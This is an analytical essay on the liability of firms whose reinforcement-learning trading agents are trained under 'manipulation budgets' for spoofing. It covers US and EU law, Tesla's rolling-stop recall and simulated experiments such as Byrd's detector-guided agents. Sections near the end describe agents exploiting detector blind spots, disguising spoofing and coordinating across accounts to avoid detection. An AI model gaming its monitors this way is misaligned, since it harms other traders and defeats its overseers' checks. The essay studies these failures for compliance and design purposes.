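The firm's best reply is that the constraint reduced spoofing from 250 days to five, which is true and might well reduce its penalty. But if an employer discovered that a human trader spoofed every day and told the trader to keep it to five days a year, that instruction would also reduce the spoofing, and it would still be evidence that the employer approved of the remaining five days.

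Approving a budget still isn't the same as intending to cancel a particular order, and a prosecutor might fail to prove that intent. Jitesh Thakkar's company wrote software for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. One function kept an order at the back of the queue at its price, where it was less likely to trade. The Justice Department prosecuted Thakkar, but at the 2019 trial the judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped the case. The jury was not persuaded of the programmer's intent by the function's usefulness for spoofing. A spoofing budget is more explicit, since nobody can say that $c$ had some other use, but it similarly doesn't prove that the people who built the program intended its orders.

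A written budget is strong evidence of knowledge if the logs show that the agent used it, but weaker evidence of purpose. It may be enough in countries where foresight or acceptance can count as intent. It might not be enough under the American spoofing ban, and a prosecutor would also want messages explaining why the budget was set at five.

This gives firms an incentive not to measure spoofing, because a firm that never defines or counts it and trains only for profit has a less incriminating record than one that measures it and sets a limit. The American criminal law doctrine of *willful blindness* partly addresses this problem by treating people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The doctrine doesn't cover a firm that never considered whether its system might spoof.

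### Whose knowledge counts as the firm's

The engineer who picked the budget may know nothing about market abuse law, and the compliance officer may not know what a Lagrange multiplier is. US federal courts generally hold a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. A software agent isn't an employee, so a prosecutor has to find a person with the necessary state of mind or combine what several people knew.

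A federal appeals court allowed the second approach in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where the bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The court approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. By that reasoning, a firm knows about its agent's spoofing if one employee knows that the agent uses its budget and another knows that the conduct is spoofing. Courts have been much less willing to combine what different employees knew into an *intent*. A single document that sets out the budget, the expected profit and the legal classification would reduce this problem, because everyone who approved it would have had all three pieces of information.

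European rules put more weight on the people who made the decision. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation also applies the ban on manipulation to individuals who take part in a company's decision to carry out the activity. The criminal directive requires countries to make a company liable if someone in a leading position commits the crime for its benefit, or if poor supervision by such a person made the crime possible. A 2023 UK act makes a company guilty of certain economic crimes when a senior manager commits them while acting within their authority. A senior manager's signature on a budget of five would therefore be useful evidence against both the manager and the firm.

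### Duties to control the agent

Regulators don't always need to prove that anyone intended manipulation, because firms have separate duties to control their trading systems. Article 17(1) of MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, sets two requirements. Trading systems must be subject to "appropriate trading thresholds and limits", and firms must have effective controls to ensure that the systems "cannot be used for any purpose" contrary to the Market Abuse Regulation. As in ESMA's briefing, only the first requirement lets the firm choose a number.

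The second requirement is to have effective controls that suit the business, and a firm could meet it and still suffer a failure. If a firm's training objective allows five spoofing days, however, one of its own controls permits the conduct that the controls have to prevent.

Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it must test that the algorithm complies with the regulation and the trading venue's rules, won't contribute to disorderly trading and doesn't behave "in an unintended manner". An agent that uses its budget would pass the last test even though it manipulates the market, because the firm trained it to spoof five days a year. A person designated by senior management must authorize the deployment. The firm must also record each material change to the software, including who made it and who approved it. If an engineer raised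 the budget from zero to five, the firm should be able to name the engineer and the person who approved the change. Under Article 17(2) of MiFID II, the regulator can ask for a description of the strategy, its parameters and its limits, so the firm can't assume that the budget will stay private.

The delegated regulation also requires an automated system that monitors the firm's trading for signs of manipulation and produces alerts by the next trading day. Under Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation, firms that professionally arrange or execute trades must report suspicious orders to the regulator without delay. A firm with a working surveillance system and a budget of five violations a year should therefore expect to report its own agent about five times a year. If it programs the surveillance system to ignore violations within the budget, it also breaks the surveillance rules.

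American rules set a standard of reasonableness. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage their financial and regulatory risks, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Rule 3110 of FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, requires supervision reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. FINRA also requires the people mainly responsible for designing a member firm's algorithmic trading strategy to register as securities traders, so the engineer who sets $d$ may be personally subject to its rules.

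In futures markets, CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires registered firms to supervise their staff and agents diligently, and a firm can violate it even if the CFTC proves no other offense. In 2017 Citigroup's brokerage business paid $25 million to settle CFTC findings that its traders had spoofed in Treasury futures and that the firm had failed to supervise them. The supervision finding is easier to apply to trained agents because it depends on what the firm did about spoofing, which can be established without proving a program's intent.

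These duties also remove much of a firm's incentive not to look for spoofing. A firm that never looks has no budget to explain, but it has to explain why it didn't test for an obvious risk. The controls need only be reasonable, which leaves room for honest mistakes, but a system designed to produce five violations a year is hard to describe as reasonably designed to achieve compliance.

### Failures that a compliance program can survive

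The law doesn't expect firms to prevent every crime by their human staff. Section 8B2.1 of the US Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges consult when they sentence firms, sets the standard for an effective compliance program, which must be "generally effective in preventing and detecting criminal conduct". A program can meet this standard even if it failed to prevent the crime for which the firm is being sentenced. The minimum requirements include written standards, board oversight, training, monitoring and a response to any crime the firm discovers.

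An effective program can greatly reduce the fine. The guidelines give each company a culpability score that starts at five, and an effective program subtracts three points. On a base fine of $1 million, this lowers the recommended range from $1–2 million to $400,000–$800,000. The reduction generally isn't available if a senior person took part in the crime, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it.

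An engineer could fairly ask how a manipulation budget differs from a bank's decision about how many compliance officers to employ. A bank with 50 knows that 100 would catch more violations. It may even have estimated how many more, then decided that the extra salaries weren't worth paying. It knows statistically that some of its traders will break the law, and it has accepted more violations to save money. Nobody calls this criminal, and no bank could operate without making a similar decision.

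The 50 officers, however, try to stop every violation they find. The bank hasn't told its traders that five are acceptable, and if it discovers one, it disciplines the trader and tries to prevent the next. The residual violations are ones the bank failed to prevent. A budget of five, by contrast, permits five violations, and training selects for the most profitable ones. Counting violations can't distinguish the two firms, since both might have five a year.

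Retraining can help distinguish a violation that was a failure from one that the budget allowed. Suppose a firm finds the sequence of orders that its agent used to spoof, blocks that sequence and trains the agent again. If the budget is zero and the violation was a failure, the new agent should have one fewer way to manipulate the market. If the budget is five, blocking the sequence frees part of the allowance, and training will push the agent toward other profitable violations that use it. Under the guidelines, a firm should respond to a crime by taking reasonable steps to prevent similar ones, including changes to its compliance program. A firm can't do this properly while its training objective leads the agent to replace the violations the firm removes.

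A written budget of zero doesn't make every violation residual. If the logs show that the finished agent still spoofs three days a year in the simulator and the firm deploys it anyway, the firm has accepted three days in practice. The reverse also holds to some extent, because an accidental violation doesn't become deliberate merely by falling within a positive budget. But a firm with a positive budget can no longer say that the whole system was designed to prevent violations.

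### A budget chosen only so that training converges

The hardest case for this distinction is a firm that has no interest in spoofing. Its engineers set $d = 0.001$ because their training method needs a policy that stays strictly below the limit, and they record this reason in the model documents. One agent would spoof at most once in a thousand years on average, for an expected gain of 40 dollars a year.

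It would be harsh to say that this firm intends to manipulate the market, and with a single agent it can't be practically certain that manipulation will occur. It probably isn't reckless either, unless its tests showed the agent spoofing. It is also unclear whether training could teach the agent to use such a small allowance. At a rate of 0.001 a year, 4,000 simulated years contain about four violations, and the 40 dollars would be too small to notice within the ordinary variation of a 2.5-million-dollar profit.

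The firm's appeal to convergence justifies a positive budget in the simulator, where no other trader can lose money, but it doesn't justify giving the finished agent the same allowance in a live market. The firm could train with $d = 0.001$, then delete the forbidden actions or add a shield, and test the combination with a target of zero. The 0.001 would then describe only one step of a calculation, much like the stopping tolerance in a numerical program. The firm should explain this in its documents and record how it removed the allowance before deployment.

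If the firm skips that step, any deliberate spoofing within the allowance is still a violation the firm permitted, however rare, so the firm couldn't honestly tell a regulator that the agent had malfunctioned. With 500 independent copies of the agent, the chance of at least one violation in a year could reach about 39%. A small budget chosen in good faith is a reasonable defense to a charge of intent, but it is a fairly weak justification for deploying an agent with any budget at all.

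### Tesla's rolling stops

Carmakers have already faced a version of this question. In October 2020, Tesla released a version of its "Full Self-Driving" test software with a feature called "rolling stop", which let a car pass through an intersection with stop signs on every road without stopping. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, makes clear that this was deliberate. It says the feature was "designed" to do this if the driver had enabled it in the settings, the car was traveling below 5.6 mph with good visibility, every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, the car would stop completely.

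NHTSA treated the failure to stop as a safety problem despite these precautions, which are sensible and more than many human drivers take when they roll through stop signs. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature. It met the regulator twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January, the day after the second meeting, to recall 53,822 vehicles. Tesla's notice, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, describes the recall as proactive. The remedy was to disable the feature rather than lower the speed limit to three miles per hour or add another condition.

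The filing estimates that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, as expected for behavior designed into the software. A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with the same driving system, partly because they might not come to a complete stop at stop signs (Fortune, 2023). That notice listed the fault with other ways the system might act unsafely at intersections, such as going straight ahead from a turn-only lane. If nobody designed those later failures, they were residual, whereas the 2022 rolling stops were permitted, and the list of conditions ruled out calling them a malfunction.

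Unlike a manipulation budget, Tesla's software kept no running total, so it permitted every rolling stop that met the conditions. US recall law covers safety defects and doesn't require proof that a company intended to break a traffic law. The filing still shows how easily design documents can establish that a company chose a behavior, but the prosecutor in an American spoofing case would also have to connect that choice to an intent to cancel orders.

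## What the constraint counts when manipulation cannot be measured exactly

Tesla's engineers could write rules for a rolling stop because a car's computer measures its speed. A trading firm has no comparable measurement of manipulation. The earlier formulas assume that the constraint cost, $c$, identifies every violation correctly, but in practice the firm has to build $c$ from what it can observe, which is mostly the agent's own orders.

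### Identical orders with different purposes

In *Jorge Lopez Gonzalez & Ors v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), the Upper Tribunal, a UK court that hears challenges to the FCA's decisions, spent 14 days on trading by three Mizuho traders in June and July 2016. The FCA relied on 233 occasions when the traders had large orders for Italian bond futures on one side of the market and small orders on the other. The traders accepted the FCA's account of the orders and disputed only their purpose. Two said they were trying to find out whether other dealers had hidden business, and the third said he was hedging trades he expected clients to request.

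The tribunal quoted an example from a 2020 High Court judgment. One seller offers to sell at £10, finds no buyer and withdraws the offer because he won't take less. Another makes the same offer only to push the price down, then withdraws it. Their behavior looks identical, but only the second has sent a false signal. A trader can break the UK rules without intending to manipulate anyone, but whether a signal is false may still depend on whether the trader wanted to trade. According to the same judgment, repeatedly placing and cancelling orders isn't by itself spoofing.

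A program that reads only orders has to give these two sellers the same score, however good it is. Long records help, because patterns in them can make one explanation more likely. By the FCA's figures, the three traders partly or fully executed 1.5% of their large orders, compared with 72% for other firms. The tribunal found that all three had deliberately manipulated the market. But as the law firm Linklaters explains in *Upper Tribunal turns trader in its latest landmark spoofing case*, no records from 2016 showed what the traders had intended, so the tribunal mainly compared how plausible the two explanations were in light of the data. It ruled on the balance of probabilities, nine years after the trades. An agent that updates its policy after every trading day can't use such rulings as a training signal.

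### Adding past orders to the state

Even when purpose is clear, the agent's state must include its recent orders, because spoofing depends on their sequence. In Byrd's example, an agent spoofs by buying at the market price, placing three bids slightly below it, selling, and then cancelling the three bids. The same eight actions would not be spoofing if they were ordered so that no bid was open when the agent sold.

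With a detector $\Theta$ that reads 20 actions, the enlarged state and the cost are

$$\tilde{s}_t = (s_t,\, a_{t-19}, \dots, a_{t-1}), \qquad c(\tilde{s}_t, a_t) = \Theta(a_{t-19}, \dots, a_t)$$

The cost now depends only on the enlarged state and the current action, so the problem is still a CMDP. But with six possible actions there are $6^{19}$ histories, or about 600 trillion, which is far too many for a table, so a neural network has to summarize them. An agent can also keep a misleading order and the sale that follows it out of the same window by sending 20 trivial messages between them.

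*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) reads a sequence step by step, keeping a running summary instead of using a fixed window. After each step, it estimates the probability that no violation has happened yet. The cost of a step depends on how far it lowers that probability. Suppose the estimate is 98% after the agent buys stock, 90% after it places a large bid, and 15% after it sells. The bid multiplies the estimate by about 0.92 and the sale by about 0.17, so *TraCeS* assigns most of the cost to the sale.

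The program learns from labels on whole sequences. This suits spoofing, because a compliance officer may be able to reject a morning's trading without knowing which order was the offense. Low and colleagues describe the learned costs as surrogates and do not claim to recover the true ones. A step gets a high cost if it appears more often in rejected sequences than in accepted ones. They also tested the method mainly on simulated robots, with labels generated from a known rule. In a market, the labels would come from people, who can't observe a trader's purpose either.

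*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) uses a related method that treats a sequence as unsafe if any stretch within it is unsafe. This rule fits manipulation imperfectly because a bid, a sale and a cancellation may look like spoofing by themselves but innocent to someone who knows that bad news came out just before the sale.

### How Byrd trained an agent against a detector

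Byrd believed that *Learning Not to Spoof* introduced the first method to discourage spoofing during training. The simulated market has 500 traders who bid at random around their own valuations, 500 who trade when the price departs from their valuations, and ten fast traders who are vulnerable to spoofing because they predict price moves from the balance of waiting orders.

Byrd first ran a hand-written spoofer in this market and cut every trader's record into blocks of 20 orders and cancellations. This produced about 2.6 million blocks, of which 84,666 (3.2%) came from the spoofer. Byrd then trained several neural networks to identify the spoofer's blocks. For each action, the networks needed only its type (order or cancellation) and its side (buy or sell). Adding prices and sizes didn't improve the results. On about 522,000 blocks held back for testing, the final detector wrongly flagged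 36 and missed one of the spoofer's.

These results are excellent, but the task was easy. The detector only had to recognize one program among a few simple kinds of trader. The labels record which program traded, so a block counts as spoofing even if the spoofer did nothing misleading in it. A similar network given only the order of placements and cancellations made just 574 errors. Real market makers are probably harder to tell from spoofers.

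Byrd then used the detector's score in two ways. In *reward shaping*, the agent keeps only part of its profit when it closes a profitable position:

$$r' = r\,(1 - \Theta)$$

A gain of 1,000 dollars counts as 200 if the score is 0.8. In *action reranking*, the reward stays the same, but before each choice the program adds every possible action to the recent history and scores the result. If $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of an action's long-run value, it then chooses at random with probabilities

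$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\,Q(s,a)\,(1 - \Theta_a)}$$

where $\Theta_a$ is the score that the history would have with action $a$ added. A valuable action that would complete a spoofing pattern becomes much less likely.

Neither reward shaping nor reranking sets a manipulation budget. Reward shaping reduces the reward in proportion to the manipulation score, so a large enough gain is still worthwhile. The hand-written spoofing policy earned 48,627 dollars a day with an average score of 0.842. If the score was about the same when it sold, an agent following that policy would still be credited with about 7,700 dollars a day, roughly 15 times what the hand-written honest policy earned. The agent's state, a set of yes-or-no facts, also leaves out its past actions, so under reward shaping the agent can't observe what the reduction depends on. Reranking uses those actions at each choice, which may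 be why it produced slightly lower scores.

### A fifty-fold difference in profit

The table gives average daily results in dollars. The last column covers the nine order-book traders other than the fastest one, which Byrd reports separately.

| Agent | Its own profit | Detector score | Result for each order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest policy | 517 | 0.000 | −1,654 |
| Learning agent that can't cancel orders | 405 | 0.000 | −1,776 |
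| Learning agent without constraints | 61,764 | 0.755 | −756,587 |
| Guided by reward shaping | 19,987 | 0.072 | −86,130 |
| Guided by action reranking | 21,871 | 0.043 | −83,964 |

Guidance clearly changed the agent's behavior. Reranking cut its average detector score by 94% and eliminated the rare but enormous losses that the unconstrained agent suffered, probably when that agent's misleading orders filled by accident. Byrd concludes that the guided agent earned its profit without learning to spoof, which is true if spoofing means a high detector score, as the paper stipulates. It is much less clear that the agent traded honestly, because it earned 54 times as much as the agent that couldn't cancel orders.

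Ordinary detector error can't easily explain the remaining 0.043. On the test data, the detector wrongly flagged about 0.007% of honest blocks. If scores were always 0 or 1, 0.043 would mean that it flagged 4.3% of the guided agent's blocks, about 600 times that rate. The detector may be less accurate for an agent unlike any of the traders it was trained on, but nobody has measured this.

Some of the profit probably came from lawful trading. The agent that couldn't cancel orders also couldn't place waiting orders. It could only buy at the going price, sell, or do nothing. Bidding slightly below the market and waiting is legal and cheaper than buying at the going price, so the comparison mixes the benefit of waiting with the benefit of spoofing.

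The other traders' losses suggest that skill doesn't fully explain the guided agent's profit. The reported averages add up to almost zero across all 1,011 traders, as they should in a market where one trader's gain is another's loss. The ten order-book traders together lost about $14,000 a day when they traded alongside the agent that couldn't cancel, and about $768,000 a day alongside the guided agent. The guided agent made only $22,000 of this, and the rest went to the thousand slower traders. Something about the guided agent's orders was making the order-book traders trade badly. Misleading bids would do this, but large bids placed to be filled might do it too.

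Three further runs would help to settle the question:

1. Train an agent that can place waiting orders but can never cancel them. If it also earns about 20,000 dollars a day, the profit comes from patience.
2. Run the guided agent twice with the same random events, once normally and once with order-book traders that ignore its waiting orders. Nandi and colleagues use paired runs of this kind. Any profit that disappears came from other traders' reactions.
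3. Take the waiting orders that caused those reactions, make them fill in the simulator, and check whether the agent ends up worse off.

An agent is close to what most people mean by a spoofer if it profits from how others react to its orders but would lose money if those orders were filled. No tribunal can do the third run with a human trader. That run would still miss agents like those in García Arenas's thesis, which mislead the market with orders they would gain from having filled.

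### Several agents, or no orders at all

Warlick (2024), in *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders*, extended the experiment under Byrd's supervision. Warlick's agent used a neural network instead of a table and also learned to spoof, although it often found profitable strategies that didn't involve spoofing. A newer detector matched the old one at 99.9% accuracy. Detection was a bigger problem when several agents shared information, because one could place the misleading orders while another sold, and neither record would look suspicious alone. A regulator who doesn't know which accounts cooperate has to test groups of them, and 20 connections to an exchange can form more than a million groups.

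*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) proposes attaching detectors like Byrd's to individual agents and running others on the firm's combined orders. This should help when the agents belong to one firm, since the firm knows which of them share profits. Manipulation can also happen outside the order book. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) concerns agents that influence market sentiment, which order-pattern detectors can't pick up.

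### A million sequences

Suppose a detector catches 99% of manipulative sequences and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. If 1,000 out of a million sequences are manipulative, the detector flags 990 of those and misses 10. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 honest sequences, so slightly more than half of its 1,989 flags are wrong.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common manipulation is:

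| Manipulative sequences per million | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000, close to the share in Byrd's data | 31,680 | 968 | 320 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 1 | 9% |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

The last row describes an honest agent. If it produces a million sequences a year, it gets about 1,000 flags for doing nothing wrong.

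A detector can also be highly accurate and still be useless. Koduru, in a project at the Stevens Institute of Technology, tested two spoofing detectors in a simulated market. One was about 99% accurate but hardly ever identified real spoofing. Spoofing was so rare that a program could be right nearly all the time by calling everything normal. The other detector, based on the language model GPT-4, never flagged anything.

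Better detectors exist, at least in simulation. In *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques*, Veryzhenko, Nasrallah and Garcia (2024) used 10.8 million simulated orders, of which 43,877 were spoofing, and report a false positive rate of 0.0006% and a false negative rate of 1.39%. They used simulated orders because labeled real cases are rare and expensive, usually requiring an investigation by auditors. They then ran the detector on real orders from Euronext Paris. Those records identify high-frequency traders but not spoofers, so the simulated error rates can't be assumed to hold for real orders. The researchers also found that the detector was sensitive to its training data.

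Missed cases are particularly hard to count. In the example with 1,000 manipulative sequences, the ten that the detector missed are among 998,011 unflagged sequences. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten, a reviewer would have to check about 258,000 unflagged sequences at random and judge each one correctly.

### How training finds the blind spot

A detector usually misses particular kinds of manipulation, and an agent trained for profit has an incentive to find them. If the misses were random, the agent couldn't exploit them.

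Suppose the agent in the 250-day example can spoof in two ways. Plain spoofing adds 40,000 dollars a day, and the detector flags 99% of such days. A disguised version adds only 15,000, and the detector flags 0.4% of days. To keep things simple, honest days are never flagged. The firm sets a budget of one flagged day a year. Spoofing plainly, the agent can use this for about one day and gain roughly 40,000 dollars. In disguise, it can spoof every day, because

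$$250 \times 0.004 = 1$$

and gain 3.75 million. A budget of one flag therefore permits 250 violations. If disguised spoofing had made up 1% of past cases, the detector might honestly have been advertised as catching about 98% of spoofing. It would catch almost none of this agent's.

The same thing happens at any shadow price. If a kind of manipulation adds profit $g$ and the detector flags it with probability $q$, the agent gains from using it when

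$$g > \lambda q$$

When $q$ is zero, no value of $\lambda$ is high enough, and a budget of zero flags doesn't help either.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) gives a minimal example with a budget of zero. A safe action has no reward and no cost. An unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a true cost of 1, but the agent's learned cost model has no data on the unsafe event and predicts zero cost for both actions, so the agent chooses the unsafe one. The training program measures the true cost afterwards and keeps raising the multiplier, but the agent's choice doesn't change because it multiplies a predicted cost of zero. A firm that relies on a detector is worse off, because its multiplier wouldn't rise.

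A zero budget on flags also hurts honest trading, and can force an honest business out of the market while disguised manipulation continues. The honest agent with 1,000 false flags a year has to drop every lawful pattern that resembles spoofing, or stop trading. Nandi and colleagues trained a detector that caught every evasive schedule in their test, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a lawful large market maker.

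One reply is to keep retraining the detector against the agent. *The Agentic Regulator* describes an earlier experiment in which a program learned to disguise its spoofing as market making. A detector trained against it kept improving until the program could avoid detection only by trading as a legitimate market maker. This is encouraging, and a firm should probably do something similar before deployment. But the method works in a simulator because the researchers know which program is the spoofer, whereas new kinds of manipulation in a real market are not labeled.

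### What remains of each guarantee

A small positive budget loses the most. Let $M$ be the number of sequences in a year, $\alpha$ the share of honest ones that the detector wrongly flags, and $\beta$ the share of manipulative ones it misses. A limit of $d$ expected flags then limits the expected number of true violations to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N] \le \frac{d - \alpha M}{1 - \alpha - \beta}$$

With a million sequences and the error rates from the example, a firm that wants to allow five violations must set its budget at about 1,005 flags, because honest trading produces 1,000. If the true rate of false flags is 0.099% instead of 0.1%, the same budget permits 15 violations. No firm knows its error rates that precisely, and they change as the agent learns, so the budget set in the code would be a very poor guide to how much manipulation to expect.

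With a budget of zero, the proof still holds, but it guarantees only that the detector flags nothing. That is enough for rules whose violations can be identified from the orders alone, such as a ban on self-trading or a cap on order size. For spoofing, zero flags means zero violations only if the detector never misses a case. A designer can achieve that by banning more than spoofing. For example, Byrd's agent that couldn't place or cancel waiting orders could not spoof, whatever its purpose, although it could still have moved prices with real purchases. Its low profit suggests what such a broad ban might cost, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the lost profit would have come from lawful trading.

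A limit on the probability of any violation becomes almost unusable as a training constraint. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of honest sequences, an honest agent with a million sequences a year is practically certain to be flagged. To keep the agent's chance of a false flag to 1% a year, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest sequence in 100 million. The limit is still useful for testing, because people can look into each flag. However, 299 clean years now show only that flagged years are rare. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright warns traders in *Notice in a nutshell win for FCA in spoofing case* that a lack of alerts doesn't mean that trading is compliant. A firm can get more out of the test by using a detector that played no part in training, because the agent will have had no chance to adapt to its blind spots. A detector built by different people on different data is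 preferable.

Ranking compliance above profit preserves the order of priorities, but it also gives the detector's errors priority over profit. An agent that minimizes its manipulation score before considering profit would choose a disguised manipulative order that scores 0.0001 over an honest one that scores 0.0002, and would prefer doing nothing to placing either. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a simulated agent that had to reach a goal under ranked safety constraints. Errors in the measured safety margins made the agent too cautious. When the margins were exact but its model of its own motion was wrong, it repeatedly broke the constraints while its calculations indicated that it was safe.

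The finite penalties that did well in the earlier discussion of ranking have trouble here too. An honest day with 4,000 sequences earns 10,000 dollars, but it would draw about four false flags and, at ten million dollars per violation, a penalty of 40 million. To make honest trading worthwhile, the firm would have to cut the penalty below 2,500 dollars per flag. If a day of spoofing gains 40,000 dollars and adds only one manipulative sequence, a penalty that small would not deter it.
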